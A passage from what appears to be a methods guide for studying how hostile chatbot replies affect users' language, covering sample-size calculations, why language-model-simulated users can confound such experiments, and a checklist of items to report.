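Before collecting data, a researcher can calculate how many users the study needs. Suppose 3% of users would write a hostile message in the week after assignment to the milder chatbot, and a hostile reply raises a complier's probability by 5 percentage points. With a first stage of 20 points, the expected difference between the chatbots' users is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 point. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level,

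users per chatbot = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / (0.05 × 0.20)² ≈ 4,600

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. The first stage is squared in the denominator, so halving it quadruples the number of users needed.

| First stage | Difference in users' language | Users per chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1.00 point | 4,600 |
| 10 points | 0.50 points | 18,000 |
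| 5 points | 0.25 points | 73,000 |
| 2 points | 0.10 points | 460,000 |

These figures use the variance at a 3% rate for both groups. Allowing for the higher rate on the hostile chatbot raises 4,600 to about 5,300. A classifier that misses half of all hostile messages would roughly double the number of users required. The assumed effect is also large. An effect of 1 point would require about 25 times as many users.

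### Why simulated users can't fill the gap

Instead of studying hundreds of thousands of people, a researcher could simulate them with language models. The researcher could describe the same 30-year-old man to a model twice, have one copy talk to a hostile chatbot and the other to a mild one, and compare what they write. The two copies would appear to be perfectly matched users.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a treatment can change who a simulated user is, which can't happen in an experiment with real people. A language model playing a user fills in whatever the user's description leaves out, and it uses the whole conversation to do so. The model may play a serious athlete if a health coach talks in technical terms, and someone less active if the coach talks in general terms.

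Lin and colleagues tested six models. In one experiment, simulated users of a given age and sex discussed a book or film with a chatbot that was biased for or against it. The researchers then asked about traits that the conversation should not change, such as race, political party and whether the user had already heard of the book or film. The answers often differed between the two conditions, though two of the smaller, older models showed little difference in the film conversations.

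Specifying more traits helped only partly. The researchers took traits the simulated users had mentioned, added them to the descriptions in both conditions and reran the conversations. Adding traits closely related to the topic often reduced the differences, but in a separate survey experiment, adding general traits such as income and education sometimes increased them. Lin and colleagues advise treating experiments on simulated users as observational studies by default.

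The danger is acute in a study of hostility because, in the text that models learn from, people who are insulted have often started the quarrel. The model may therefore play an insulted user as a more quarrelsome person, which would reproduce the confounding that the instrument was supposed to remove. A researcher could ask both copies of the simulated user how often they swore at chatbots last month. Different answers would reveal the problem, but the copies could still differ in other ways if their answers matched.

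### What to report

Lal and colleagues recommend reporting the instrumental and ordinary estimates side by side, with confidence intervals, along with the first stage and the intention-to-treat effect. The list below adds what readers need to judge a chatbot study, using the original coin-flip example.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The feature of the output, where and when the researcher measured it, and how accurately | At least one hostile reply in the app |
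| Outcome | The feature of the user's language, the period, and whether it is missing for anyone | Any hostile message in the following week, recorded for every user |
| Source of randomness | Who or what made the assignment, with what odds, and how many independent units there are | A fair coin for each of 20,000 new users |
| Compliers | Whose exposure changes, and what share of users they are | The 20% who would receive a hostile reply from A but not from B |
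| First stage | The change in exposure, with an interval and F | 20 points (18.9 to 21.1), F of 1,330 |
| Intention-to-treat effect | The difference in language between the assigned groups | 1.0 point (0.5 to 1.5) |
| Likely violations | Each suspected problem and the direction in which it moves the estimate | Curtness raises it if it makes users hostile; slowness lowers it if users write less |
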